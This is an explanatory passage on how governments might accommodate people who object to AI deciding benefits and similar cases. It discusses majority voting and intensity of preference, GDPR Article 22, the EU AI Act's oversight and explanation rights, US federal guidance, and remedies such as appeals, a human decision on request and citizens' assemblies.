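Majority voting also doesn't measure how much people care. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a majority should still win if its members hardly care about the outcome and the minority cares intensely. In the hypothetical towns below, people rate the use of AI for benefits decisions from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100 (strongly in favour), and anyone whose rating is above 50 votes for it.

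| Town | Ratings | Average | Vote for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | Everyone gives 56 | 56 | 100% |
| Divided | 70% give 80, 30% give 0 | 56 | 70% |
| Divided, with a mild majority | 70% give 60, 30% give 0 | 42 | 70% |

The lukewarm town and the divided town have the same average, but hardly anyone in the lukewarm town would mind much whether the government went ahead. In the divided town, three in ten people would live under a system they strongly oppose.

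The vote also gives the same result in both divided towns. In the town with a mild majority, supporters are 10 points from neutral and opponents are 50. Weighting these distances by the size of each group gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 in favour and 0.3 × 50 = 15 against. By this measure, the opposition is about twice as strong as the support, but the AI still wins the vote by 70% to 30%.

Dahl did not think any constitutional rule could reliably solve this problem. People can't observe how strongly someone else feels, only what that person says and does, so one person's 0 may mean no more than another's 20. If governments gave extra weight to strong feelings, people would have a reason to exaggerate them. Strong feelings can also be wrong. Many white Southerners cared intensely about keeping racial segregation, but that did not give them a right to it.

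A government could test how much people care about having a human decide by making that option less convenient, for example with a longer wait. But a month's delay is a nuisance to someone with savings and may be impossible for someone who can't pay the rent, so people's choices would reflect their wealth as well as their conviction.

How strongly people object is more useful for designing a remedy than for deciding who should win. A right to a human decision would cost little and achieve little in the lukewarm town, because few people would use it. It would cost much more in the divided town, but it would spare up to 30% of the population something they find hard to accept.

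### What European law requires

European law already gives objectors some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as for decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

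The most important exception for public services allows national or EU law to authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. A parliamentary majority can therefore overrule the objectors. German administrative law, for example, permits fully automated decisions where a legal provision allows them and officials have no discretion. The second condition should exclude many moral decisions, which usually require judgement. The GDPR would not normally govern a European version of Louisiana's parole score, because a separate EU directive with a similar rule covers criminal penalties.

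The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole, because an agency could have a person approve whatever the computer suggested. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in a case about a bank that refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score.

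Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in late 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the structure of a ban with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text in April 2026 restored that structure and clarified that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The existing article applies until the member states and Parliament agree on a new text.

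For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by disregarding or overriding its output. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision involving such a system ask for an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article lets people insist that a human decide instead.

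A law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the Act's requirements.

| Provision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as courts, policing and essential public services | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, for high-risk systems that public authorities already use when these dates arrive | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
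| Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026 |

The postponement may also make Article 86 hard to use for now. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those that don't apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to explain.

### Federal rules in the United States

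In a 2025 memorandum, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. These include testing, monitoring and human oversight. Where appropriate, people must also be able to get a timely human review of harmful decisions and appeal them. Agencies had 365 days to document that they comply, and they must publicly disclose any exceptions they grant, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

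The 2025 memorandum gives people a review after the decision but no general right to refuse AI beforehand. It dropped the Biden administration's 2024 requirement that agencies let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so it has no effect on Louisiana's parole law.

Thorough human review can even take a system out of the high-impact category. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if officials independently check the data behind it and evaluate its logic before adopting it. This is sensible if the officials really do these checks, but otherwise the agency avoids the safeguards in the cases where they matter most.

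### Advice and appeals

Limiting AI to advice is the most popular remedy in experiments, and it keeps a person accountable for the result. It satisfies people who object only to AI making the final decision, but not the firmest objectors, who want no machine involved at all.

It also works only if officials are free to disagree with the advice. Nevada planned to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees could simply sign if they agreed with the AI. If they disagreed, they would have to revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy, so agreeing would be much less trouble. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* similarly criticizes the GDPR for having no standard for judging the quality of human review. An agency could set one by giving officials enough time, checking how often they overrule the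 AI and having experts reassess a random sample of cases.

Appeals cost less because only some people use them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, note that US proposals to regulate AI have focused on checking systems in advance and as a whole. They argue that individuals also need a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the fair procedures that courts already require. A system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about one person, who may be the only one with evidence of the mistake.

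However, an appeal comes too late for someone who objects to a machine judging her at all. It also helps only people who know they can appeal, have the energy to do so and can manage without the money in the meantime. An agency could reduce that last problem by continuing to pay existing claimants until a person has heard the appeal.

### A human on request

Letting claimants choose to have an official decide their case, before anyone knows the result, deals with the objection more directly. If 15% of 100,000 claimants did so, officials would decide 15,000 cases. The table uses Nevada's times for contested claims, an assumed half-hour for each simple claim, and 1,600 working hours a year for each official.

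| Type of case | Time per case | Total for 15,000 cases | Full-time officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested claim, decided by an official | 3 hours | 45,000 hours | 28 |
| Simple claim, decided by an official | 30 minutes | 7,500 hours | 5 |
| AI's recommendation, checked by an official | 5 minutes | 1,250 hours | 1 |

Deciding contested claims by hand would take 43,750 more hours a year than checking the AI's recommendations. If an official's time cost £30 an hour, the difference would be about £1.3 million a year, or £13 for each of the 100,000 applicants. That seems affordable for a decision about someone's income, though the money could pay for other services.

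Demand could be higher than 15%. If a quarter of applicants chose an official, in line with the 2023 Swiss survey, contested claims would need 47 officials.

Too few staff would soon cause long delays. If the office hired 20 officials instead of 28 for the contested claims, it could decide about 10,700 cases a year. After one year, about 4,300 people would be in the queue and a new applicant would wait nearly five months. After two years, the wait would be almost ten months.

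The choice could also lead to unequal treatment. If officials approved 80% of claims and the AI would have approved 75% of the same claims, the 15,000 people who chose an official would receive 750 more approvals than the AI would have given them. Well-informed applicants would soon learn to choose an official. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a related pattern in legal services and online content moderation, where well-off or select people get human attention and everyone else gets automation.

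Objectors could also end up worse off. If officials wrongly refused 6% of claims and the AI 3%, those 15,000 people would suffer 900 wrongful refusals instead of 450. An adult may accept that risk because of her convictions, but if she is wrongly refused, her children go without the money too. The office should publish both error rates and apply the same rules whether an official or the AI decides. It could also have officials and the AI each decide a random sample of the other's cases, to check whether similar people get similar results.

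### Exemptions and citizens' assemblies

Some countries exempt pacifists from military service, and a government could similarly exempt people with a deep conviction against AI from automated decisions. But officials would then have to judge whose conviction is sincere, which favours articulate people. Letting anyone request a human decision-maker without giving a reason would avoid this problem.

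Neither arrangement works for every decision. An office can assess one person's claim by hand without affecting anybody else's. But a kidney patient's place on a waiting list depends on how the hospital ranks everyone else, so she can't leave the software's ranking without losing her place or changing other people's. In such cases, a hospital can usually offer at most a say in the rules and a person who checks for mistakes.

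A citizens' assembly is one way to give people that say. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the selection to match the population, and give them time to hear experts and discuss the question before making recommendations. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two smaller versions, citizens' juries of 18 people each that met for five days in Britain in 2019. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that were easier to explain. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. A government that applied a single standard to hospitals and courts would miss this difference.

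A citizens' assembly can show why people hold their views and how strongly, which a yes-or-no vote can't, and it may find a compromise that neither side had considered. But it can't consent on the objectors' behalf. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a lottery for 100 seats would select about 10 of its members, who would still be outvoted. If the assembly were about benefits, the organisers could reserve extra seats for claimants, because the result would affect them directly, and publish the minority's reasons beside the majority's recommendation. The government could then answer those reasons before deciding, and reconvene the assembly after the system had run for a year.
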